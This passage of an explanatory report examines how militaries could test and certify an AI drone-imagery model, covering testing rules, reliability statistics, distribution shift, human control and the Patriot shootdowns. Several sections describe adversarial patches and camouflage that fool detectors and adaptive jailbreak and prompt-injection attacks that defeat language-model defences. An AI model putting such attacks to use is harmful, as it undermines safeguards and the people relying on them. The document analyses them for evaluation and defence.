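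The right balance between false flags and misses also depends on the mission. A unit escorting a convoy through country where launchers may be hiding would accept many false flags to avoid one miss. A unit planning strikes beside a town might accept more misses instead, because a false flag on a school bus could contribute to an attack on it. Engineers can usually shift a detector in either direction by changing how confident it must be before it flags something. The force would need test results for each setting it meant to use, but the traffic laboratory tested only one.

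### Britain, NATO and the European Defence Agency

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry's work, so it would apply to the drone model even if the model fired no weapons. It emphasizes accountability more than the American guidebook does. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer for responsible AI, and teams must assess ethical risks and manage the system from planning to retirement.

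JSP 936 implements principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, including that AI must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. British military equipment already needs a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. A supplier can therefore use the safety case to present test evidence and argue that the evidence applies to the way the force will use the system.

NATO came closer to proposing a certificate. In February 2023, its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it hoped to finish that year. The standard was meant to help companies and institutions show that their projects followed international law and NATO's values. When NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, it was still planning an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI, so suppliers probably could not yet rely on a shared way to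 produce the evidence they needed.

A NATO certificate could save a supplier from answering the same questions about lawfulness and accountability in every member state. It would be less useful for judging performance, because that depends on where the system is used. Norway and Türkiye could both accept that a company had built the drone model responsibly, but each would still have to find out whether it works over its own terrain.

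The European Defence Agency helps EU governments develop military equipment together. In 2025 it published a white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, which draws on work by ministries, companies and researchers. Shared terms and methods are useful because the AI Act does not cover purely military systems. But the agency does not approve weapons, so a supplier could follow its advice and still face separate tests in every country.

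### What is known about Chinese military testing

China's armed forces have a formal testing process that resembles the American one, at least on paper. Regulations in force since February 2022 set out three stages: performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service. China also has a large set of national military standards (GJB), including GJB 9001C, which covers quality management at companies that supply the military. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) therefore already works with certificates, but a GJB 9001C certificate covers the supplier's procedures, as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does.

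Much less is public about how the PLA tests AI. The best evidence comes from articles by Chinese officers and defence researchers in professional journals. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of these articles. The officers and researchers worried about scarce military data, networks that an enemy could disrupt, and whether soldiers could trust AI systems at all. These concerns are very similar to those in the Pentagon's guidebook.

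These articles show what some experts thought, but they are not test results or official policy. The experts may also stress problems that their own institutes want money to solve. The PLA publishes nothing comparable to the American guidebook, and no independent auditor publicly reports on its projects. Outsiders can read about American testing failures because Congress pays people to look for them, so a comparison based on published failures could make the PLA look better than it is. But the lack of published test results does not show that the PLA tests badly, and a foreign government has too little evidence to judge how well it tests.

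### Does the Pentagon have enough testers?

The American process needs skilled people, and the Pentagon has been cutting some of them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from about 94 people to 46. He said a review had found redundant work there that the law did not require, and that this work slowed the delivery of good weapons. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the armed services committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

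The Pentagon's responsible AI division is also short of staff. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten posts, and in April 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). These figures come from a report published on 14 October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The Pentagon council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with both of the GAO's recommendations, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports, but officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

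The GAO also surveyed ten of more than 300 AI projects. Six of the teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). If anything, that is a good sign, because testers are supposed to find risks. More worryingly, three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest.

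Hiring alone would not solve the problem. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes testers who have never worked with autonomous systems and AI specialists who have never worked in military testing. It leaves its section on test ranges and tools for a later addendum. In 2026 the department was looking for a platform for evaluating AI, which suggests that its existing tools were not enough.

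Hegseth replies that the old process is itself dangerous. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A cheap drone may be obsolete before a two-year test programme ends, and soldiers will have fought without it in the meantime.

The GAO partly supports him, since it also thinks weapons testing could be faster. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a December 2025 report in which the GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with those of leading companies. The companies involve testers early, test repeatedly with digital models and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for its most expensive weapons largely lacked these practices. The department agreed fully with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations and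 partly with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, on continuous input from users, saying its policy already covered this. But testers can get involved early only if there are enough of them, which is hard to reconcile with halving the operational test office.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 treated the risk of moving too slowly as greater than the risk of imperfect AI. It created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive rules, including those on testing and certification. The board cannot waive requirements set by statute, so a major weapon would still need its operational test. The drone model, as a small software purchase, would have less protection from a waiver. A waiver could be sensible where a rule requires a test that is irrelevant to the system. But because the board exists to remove barriers, it may notice the delay a test causes more readily than the faults the test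 might have found.

Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's newest plan, relies instead on evidence from competitions, exercises and combat. Hegseth set it up on 30 September to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The project's two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that this evidence would decide which systems the military buys in quantity, and that the systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

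Their argument is strong because combat is more realistic than any test range, and a supplier cannot choose the conditions. But according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the office they lead also recommends how to allocate funding, is developing a way to buy systems faster, and can influence testing priorities. The office would need an independent tester to report when a system it favours isn't working.

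Errors are also hard to count in combat. On a test range, the staff place every lorry themselves, so they can count how many the drone model missed. In a war, nobody knows where all the lorries are. The analysts learn about the lorries the model flagged, and perhaps about a missed one that later fired at them, but not about the rest. The model could look better in combat than it did on the range simply because nobody saw most of its mistakes.

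## How much can tests prove about reliability and robustness?

Suppose the drone model flies over a test range and flags every lorry placed there. It may be very good, or it may be mediocre and have been lucky. Testers can calculate how likely a bad model would be to get the same result, and this puts an upper limit on how often the model fails. The calculation works well for ordinary errors in familiar conditions. It becomes impractical when failures have to be extremely rare, and it is no longer valid when conditions change or an enemy is trying to fool the model.

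### From faultless trials to a failure rate

Let p be the model's true chance of missing a lorry. If each pass over a lorry is independent of the others, the chance of n passes without a miss is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually set the upper limit at the value of p that would produce such a good run only one time in 20:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen trials this is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

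To claim that the model misses fewer than one lorry in 1,000 on open roads by day, the force needs about 3,000 passes without a miss. A range that can stage 30 passes a day would need 100 days. If the model misses one lorry, the force needs about 4,740 passes in total, with no second miss. The traffic authority's requirement of 95 vehicles in 100 takes far fewer passes to check, either 59 without a miss or 200 with no more than four misses.

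The testers should choose the number of passes in advance. If they plan for 3,000 and extend the test to 4,740 only when the model misses a lorry, a model that misses one lorry in 1,000 on average gets a second chance and would pass the test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A 3,000-pass test that allows no misses would also fail a good model, one that misses only one lorry in 10,000, about a quarter of the time.

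### When failures have to be very rare

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

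This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving. Crashes of all kinds are much more common than deaths, so 1.6 million crash-free miles, about a month's driving, would be enough to show that the cars crash no more often than human drivers.

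On a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the estimate that 100 cars would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers, not whether a car already in mass use has proved safe. Similarly, an armed force could collect evidence very quickly by fielding thousands of drones, but only after making the decision that the evidence was supposed to inform.

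Aircraft software has to meet an even stricter standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the developer would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a popular shortcut, in which developers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, the developers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The exception to these long testing times is a system that rarely receives inputs in use but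 can be tested quickly. If it gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough.

The drone model is well within these limits while a person checks its flags, because the force can tolerate misses at a rate that a test range can measure. If the force let the model trigger a weapon, it might want to show that the model wrongly flags fewer than one bus in a million. That would take three million passes without an error, or 274 years of testing at 30 passes a day.

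Rob Ashmore of Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, thinks a failure rate is worth calculating where possible. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), he shows that this can be done in at least one meaningful case but doubts that it is practical in every case, so he expects standards not to require it. A supplier that does only what a standard requires may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk. A military buyer should ask for the failure rate anyway, at least for a model like this one.

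### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

The 3,000-pass calculation leaves out what the developers knew about the model before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to include that knowledge without overrating the system. The method is a cautious form of Bayesian inference, which updates an initial degree of belief as evidence comes in.

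The assessor first states a goal that the developers were trying to reach, a failure rate of e, and a degree of confidence, c, that they reached it. Zhao and colleagues then assume the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement. In the worst case, a model that missed the goal fails at a rate only just above the claim, p, where tests have most trouble exposing it. After n faultless trials, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least:

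c(1 − e)^n / [c(1 − e)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the drone model's developers aimed for one miss in 10,000, and the force only needs to claim one in 1,000. If the assessor was 90% confident beforehand that the developers had reached their goal, about 830 faultless passes would raise confidence in the claim to 95%. If the assessor was only 10% confident, it would take about 5,700, nearly twice as many as the classical test. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it would take 69 million miles with strong initial confidence and 476 million with weak, compared with 275 million for the classical test.

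The saving depends entirely on whether the initial 90% is justified. For cars, Zhao and colleagues would base it on evidence such as simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means and the track record of earlier systems of similar quality. A civilian certificate could be part of this evidence. An assessor could also count the tests behind the certificate, provided the new conditions are no harder than those in the tests.

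Zhao and colleagues examine that condition too, with a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and is about to move to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, all the earlier miles count and the car needs no new ones. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is far more than the first city required, because the assessor had good reasons to trust the design there but has only a comparison that may be wrong for the second city.

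In the same example, if the assessor's confidence in the comparison is 10% or less, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero, however far the car has driven in the first city. The armed force is in roughly the same position with the traffic certificate, because nobody could seriously claim that finding lorries from a drone over a war zone is no harder than finding them from a mast above a junction. On this cautious method, even millions of faultless trials at junctions would not support a claim about the drone. The force would first need some direct evidence about drones.

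### Why war breaks the assumptions

All these calculations assume independent trials, drawn from the conditions of use, on a system that stays the same.

Video test results can easily fail to be independent. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, and they may all show the same lorry. If the model finds the lorry in the first frame, it will probably find it in the next, so the testers have effectively seen about one success. Separate passes can also resemble each other. Suppose the 3,000 passes came from 30 flights, and the light during each flight determined whether the model found everything or nothing. The testers would effectively have 30 trials, and the upper limit would be 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

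*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) concedes that independence is "only approximate, at best" for the successive decisions of a car's safety monitor. Statisticians can allow for this dependence. For example, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the chance of another failure immediately after a failure as a separate unknown. But testers then need evidence about how much failures cluster, which a count of passes alone does not provide.

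Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with how detailed the records are. In their example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, twice by braking unnecessarily and twice by failing to brake. They show that an assessor whose log records only "four failures", without separating the two kinds, can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious.

The second assumption, that the tests reflect the conditions of use, is the one an enemy can directly make false. Suppose the model misses one lorry in 2,000 on open roads and one in five under trees. If 1% of the test passes are over trees, the model will miss about one lorry in 400 during testing. If the enemy then moves 60% of its lorries under trees in wartime, the same model will miss about one in eight, even though the test result was correct for the mixture of roads and trees on the range.

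Testers can reduce this problem by reporting a separate rate for each kind of terrain, so that a commander can combine the rates to match the unit's destination. But each rate needs its own trials. Testing ten kinds of terrain by day and by night, with 3,000 passes for each combination, takes 60,000 passes. Adding smoke, snow and different types of vehicle multiplies that number again. The European Defence Agency considers it unfeasible to test every possible scenario as systems become more autonomous.

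The third assumption is that the system stays the same, so the result applies only to the version that flew. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 makes that assumption harder to satisfy. It requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, according to War on the Rocks, an American defence-policy magazine. A test range running 30 passes a day could complete 900 in that time. If all were faultless, they would support a claim of at most one miss in 300.

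### How accurate is Maven?

The closest real counterpart to the drone model is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It has since grown into a targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. In the most recent public figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

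These figures seem to come from a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, and later reports mostly repeat them. Manson also reported that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. The figures are from an Army unit's own evaluations, for which there is no published test report. The public doesn't know how many objects the testers used, how hard they were to see, or how many of Maven's errors were misses rather than false flags.

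Maven could still help analysts even if the figures are accurate. If the figures are detection rates, and the analysts and Maven make unrelated mistakes, together they would find about 94% of the objects. In practice, they probably struggle with many of the same objects, such as a tank under a net, so the gain would be smaller. A commander deciding whether to use Maven needs to know how well analysts do with it and without it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, similarly says that users will judge an AI system against the performance they had before it.

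Newer public information is mostly about speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, ten times what was possible before the system. War on the Rocks reports a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days, and says that the Pentagon cannot independently check whether the gap between Maven and its analysts has narrowed. Image models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the gap may well have closed, but nobody outside the programme can tell.

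*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, instead examined the results of Maven's early use in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the US military introduced AI there, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI targeting had already made strikes safer. It is weaker evidence about the model itself, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, which could have increased civilian harm with or without AI.

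### Snow, missing turrets and distribution shift

Maven's trouble with snow is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it meets in use. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book about Maven, gives another example from Ukraine, where the algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A person can still recognise such a tank, but the model had learned only from pictures of tanks with turrets, their most recognisable part.

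The review adds that one algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled pictures, and that more than 1,500 algorithms were narrowed to about two dozen for Ukraine. Choosing the best of a large group is sensible, but the best scores can overstate accuracy. If 1,500 algorithms were each right 60% of the time, and each was tested on a separate set of 100 pictures, the highest score would probably be about 76%. The developers would have to test the chosen algorithms again on new pictures to find out how accurate they were.

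Accuracy can drop even without a dramatic change in the data. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known collection of pictures for training image models, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures.

Satellite pictures show a larger effect. WILDS, a collection of tests for distribution shift that a Stanford-led team published in 2021, includes a task in which a model identifies how a building or piece of land is used. A standard model trained on pictures taken before 2013 was right on 53% of pictures from 2016 onwards, but on only 32% of those from Africa, the worst region. A military buyer who saw only the overall figure would badly overestimate the model's accuracy on a mission there.

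These models are old, and larger ones trained on more varied pictures usually cope better, but no theory yet lets a tester predict how a model will behave in untested conditions. A bridge engineer who has tested a beam with ten tonnes can say something about how it will bear nine, but a tester who has tried the drone model in light and heavy snow can't be sure about sleet. The National Academies explain that sensors have always produced noisy and incomplete data, but that many AI models stand out because their response to it is so poorly understood. They often fail in brittle, unexpected ways.

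### When an enemy looks for the failures

An enemy, unlike snow, hides lorries deliberately. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes an American test in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect a group of Marines. On the seventh day, they challenged the Marines to reach the robot without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight Marines, because it had learned to recognise people walking.

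The Marines needed no knowledge of the software. An attacker who has a copy of the model can go further and calculate, for every pixel in a picture, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would lower the model's score for "vehicle". He then changes all the pixels at once, each in whichever direction lowers the score. This is an adversarial attack, an input or a change to the surroundings made on purpose to cause an error. In 2015, for example, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice. An image-recognition model had called the original a panda with 58% confidence, and it called the altered picture a gibbon with 99% confidence.

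An enemy can change the objects a drone films, though he can rarely edit the video itself. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a model classified it as a different sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

Andrew Du and colleagues tested a similar attack on an aerial detector in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022). They printed computer-designed patterns and placed them on or around cars, which made the detector much less effective. Weather, light and distance all make aerial detectors harder to fool, so a pattern that works in a car park may not work against a drone at 3,000 metres. But an army that already puts nets over its lorries could print a pattern on the nets at little extra cost.

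If the traffic company sells its civilian model to anyone who will pay, the enemy can buy a copy and practise attacking it in private. A purely military model is harder to obtain, though an attack designed on one model often works on another trained on similar data.

Defences against these attacks are also hard to test, because an attacker can study the defence before choosing a method. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading AI conference. Seven relied on the same effect, which made the attacker's calculation harder without making the model much more robust. The researchers adapted their attacks to these seven defences and broke six completely and the other partly. The inventors had tested their defences mostly against attacks that were not adapted to them.

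### What a mathematical certificate guarantees

Mathematicians can avoid this contest between attack and defence by proving that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. The best-known method for large image models is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter provided a firm mathematical basis in 2019. The user makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and has the model classify them all. The class with the most votes is the answer. A small malicious change makes little difference to the vote because it is small compared with the random noise.

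The proof gives a distance, R, within which no change to the picture can alter the answer:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the winning class's share of the vote, and pB is the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. To measure the distance between two pictures, the user squares the change in each colour value of each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

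Suppose the brightness of each colour runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 99% of the copies "lorry" and 1% "tractor". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

A distance of 1.16 is very small. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. An attacker who spread the change evenly over all of them could alter each by only 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Suppose he instead puts a printed patch on the lorry's roof that covers 50 by 50 pixels, 5% of the picture, and changes each colour value there by 0.5. The distance is then 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 37 times the guaranteed distance. At that strength, the largest patch the certificate would cover is one pixel.

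More votes would not help much. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, and even a unanimous vote of that size would give a guaranteed distance of only about 1.9 at this noise level. Stronger noise extends the guarantee but makes the model less accurate. On ImageNet, their best model gave a correct answer with a guaranteed distance of at least 0.5 for 49% of pictures.

Other methods deal with patches directly. PatchCleanser (Xiang et al., 2022) covers different parts of the picture in turn and compares the model's outputs. For 62% of ImageNet pictures, it guaranteed the correct label against any single square patch covering 2% of the picture. This guarantee is much more relevant to a lorry with something on its roof. But the ImageNet task is to name the main object in a picture, whereas the drone model has to find small vehicles in a wide scene. The enemy may also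 use two patches or a net, which this guarantee does not cover.

A mathematical certificate is quite different from the certificate a certification body issues. It guarantees that a model's answer for one picture will stay the same under one kind of change, and anyone who can rerun the calculation can check this without trusting the developer. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, so a valid certificate can cover a mistake, such as identifying an ambulance as an army lorry. A certification body's certificate covers a whole product and rests on the judgement of the people who tested it. A supplier could truthfully call its model "certified robust" on the strength of a mathematical certificate alone, so a buyer should ask which kind is meant.

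### Formal verification and language models

Randomised smoothing leaves a small chance of error, because it estimates the vote from a sample. Formal verification removes that chance by analysing the network's arithmetic. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used it on experimental networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that advise drones how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network would never give a certain kind of advice when another aircraft was in a certain position.

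Katz and colleagues also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as networks grow. Tools have improved greatly since then, and some can now verify narrow properties of image networks with millions of parameters, though these properties still mostly concern small changes to a given picture. Another difficulty is stating the requirement exactly. Katz and colleagues could do this because distance and angle are numbers, but nobody can write a formula for what a lorry looks like from the air, so nobody can prove that a network will always find one.

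Language models are much larger, and they accept almost any text. By late 2026, no published method could prove that a leading language model will behave well for every prompt. Their reliability is also very uneven. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a 2025 test on which advanced models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. They made up answers as much as 94% of the time when asked about things that don't exist. Newer models may do better, but an intelligence officer could learn very little about her own task from an average over such different tasks.

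Many defences for language models have failed against attacks adapted to them, as earlier defences for image models did. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, two kinds of attack that CAICT's tests also include. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

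A low success rate for attacks can be misleading even when it is accurate, because an enemy can try many times. In a public competition in 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules, and more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. If an enemy sends 100 malicious reports to an agent that reads incoming reports, and each has an independent 3% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one will succeed. The average rate is what matters for accidental errors, but to judge the risk from attacks, the force has to know how many tries the enemy gets and whether anyone would notice the failed ones.

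### Which claims can tests support?

| Claim about the drone model | What could support it | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| It misses fewer than one lorry in 20 on open roads by day | 200 passes with at most four misses | Well supported, for that version and those roads |
| It misses fewer than one lorry in 1,000 there | About 3,000 independent passes without a miss | Supported, if the force can afford the flights |
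| It keeps up its performance in snow, smoke and woods | Separate passes in each condition | Supported for the conditions tested, with little to say about others |
| A tiny change to a picture won't alter its answer | A mathematical proof | Certain, or nearly so, for that picture and that size of change |
| It withstands camouflage and printed patches | Attempts by skilled attackers who know the model | Only as strong as the attackers' skill, time and access |
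| It wrongly flags fewer than one bus in a million | Three million faultless passes | Out of reach on a test range |
| It will withstand whatever an enemy invents | Nothing available | Unsupported |

A certifier has most to gain from careful wording in the row on camouflage. A laboratory can support a claim such as "Five specialists with a full copy of the model spent three weeks trying to hide lorries from it, and succeeded with two of their 40 designs." This is more useful than "robust against adversarial attack", which nobody can support, because a commander could use it to judge whether the enemy is likely to have better specialists or more than three weeks.

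## Can a certificate show that people can control the system?

Even a model that passes every test will sometimes be wrong in service, and people then have to catch the error before it does harm. NSPM-11 calls this controllability. A certifier can test part of it in a laboratory, such as whether the off switch works. The rest depends on who is watching the system, how well they know it, and how busy they are, so testing the model alone cannot show that people can control the system.

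### From noticing a problem to a safe state

Suppose the drone model starts flagging the vans at a village market as army lorries. An analyst has to notice that something is wrong and recognise that the model has made a mistake rather than found a convoy. She needs enough time to act before the targeting staff rely on the flags, and a working way to delete them or stop the model. Finally, the system has to reach a safe state, which switching off the model won't achieve if copies of the flags are already on three other screens.

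The attempt fails if any one of these five steps fails. If each step succeeds 95% of the time once the earlier ones have (an invented figure), the analyst stops the error about 77% of the time. If a manufacturer made the last two steps, the button and the shutdown, work every time, this would rise only to about 86%.

### What ISO/IEC's specification covers

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, is an international specification for the technical side of control. Under TS 8200, a system is controllable if it shows its state to a controller well enough to be controlled, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. The controller can be a person or another machine, so a system could meet both conditions without a person monitoring it.

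A state is a stage of operation, such as "flagging" or "paused". A state is safe if it neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states are unsafe, including those whose safety is uncertain. In an "out of control state", the system cannot receive or carry out instructions, for example because its radio link has failed.

A system can fail and still be safe, as in ISO/IEC's example of an AI system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicted that the borrower wouldn't repay. The drone model could also be unsafe while flagging vehicles as specified, if a broken link prevented the analyst from pausing it.

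Controllers act through control points, such as a switch or a software command. To transfer control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over, perhaps with a confirmation. For example, when the night analyst relieves the day analyst, a tester could check whether there is a moment when each thinks the other is in charge.

These definitions suggest tests for the drone model, though not for every step:

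| Step | Possible test | Does it need real operators? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Plant wrong flags and count how many the analysts catch | Yes |
| Understand it | Ask analysts what state the system is in and what it will do next | Yes |
| Have time to act | Time the analysts from the wrong flag to their response, at a realistic workload | Yes |
| Have a working means | Send thousands of pause commands, including over a weak link | No |
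| Reach a safe state | Check that the model stops and that wrong flags disappear from every screen | Mostly no |

The tests without operators can be quick. A laboratory that sent a pause command every ten seconds would send 3,000 in less than eight and a half hours. If the model paused every time, the calculation used for missed lorries would support a claim that it fails to pause for fewer than one command in 1,000 under the conditions tested. The laboratory should repeat the test with an overloaded computer and a jammed link, because a force is most likely to lose control in those conditions.

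ISO/IEC acknowledge that a deep-learning system can always have unidentified states, because its designers cannot determine all its possible outputs in advance. They also call controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight", which means that oversight depends on controllability but may require more. A certificate based on TS 8200 could show that an analyst can stop the model, but it would not show that she would know when to stop it.

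### How control failed in the Patriot batteries

People were formally in control of the US Patriot batteries that shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains what went wrong. A battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if a person authorises it, while one in automatic mode fires unless a person stops it.

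The automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve every step, and the Army came to rely on the mode after using it in the 1991 Gulf War. According to NDTV, the Pentagon envisions a similar shift in its 2026 targeting doctrine.

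After a battery shot down the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare. One battery was still in automatic mode, so its first available launcher fired. The interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile.

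In ISO/IEC's terms, standby was a good control point. It prevented firing while the launchers were in it, and they changed state when ordered. But the officer either didn't know or didn't remember that the battery was in automatic mode. A laboratory could have tested the switch repeatedly without discovering this problem.

Tests of the interceptors would have been reassuring too. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile, so even a very low rate of identification errors could bring down an aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, or two of 11.

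The crews were also badly prepared for so many friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly to counter ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Official policy required "positive human control", but according to Hawley nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than having a person at the console. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

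The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts this is enough, because people struggle to stay alert for long periods when little happens. A general described the job to the Army's researchers as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so his criticism isn't just hindsight. However, the account of how the Army ignored him is his own.

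After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, though no more missiles came. Many civilian products can be made safe by stopping them, but a defensive weapon may have no state that is safe for everyone. A certifier would therefore have to specify whom a "safe state" protects.

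### Do people follow a machine's wrong advice?

The Patriot crews trusted a system that was wrong, an example of what researchers call automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine. The crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded computers that were right, which fits what researchers call algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's good advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice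 was correct.

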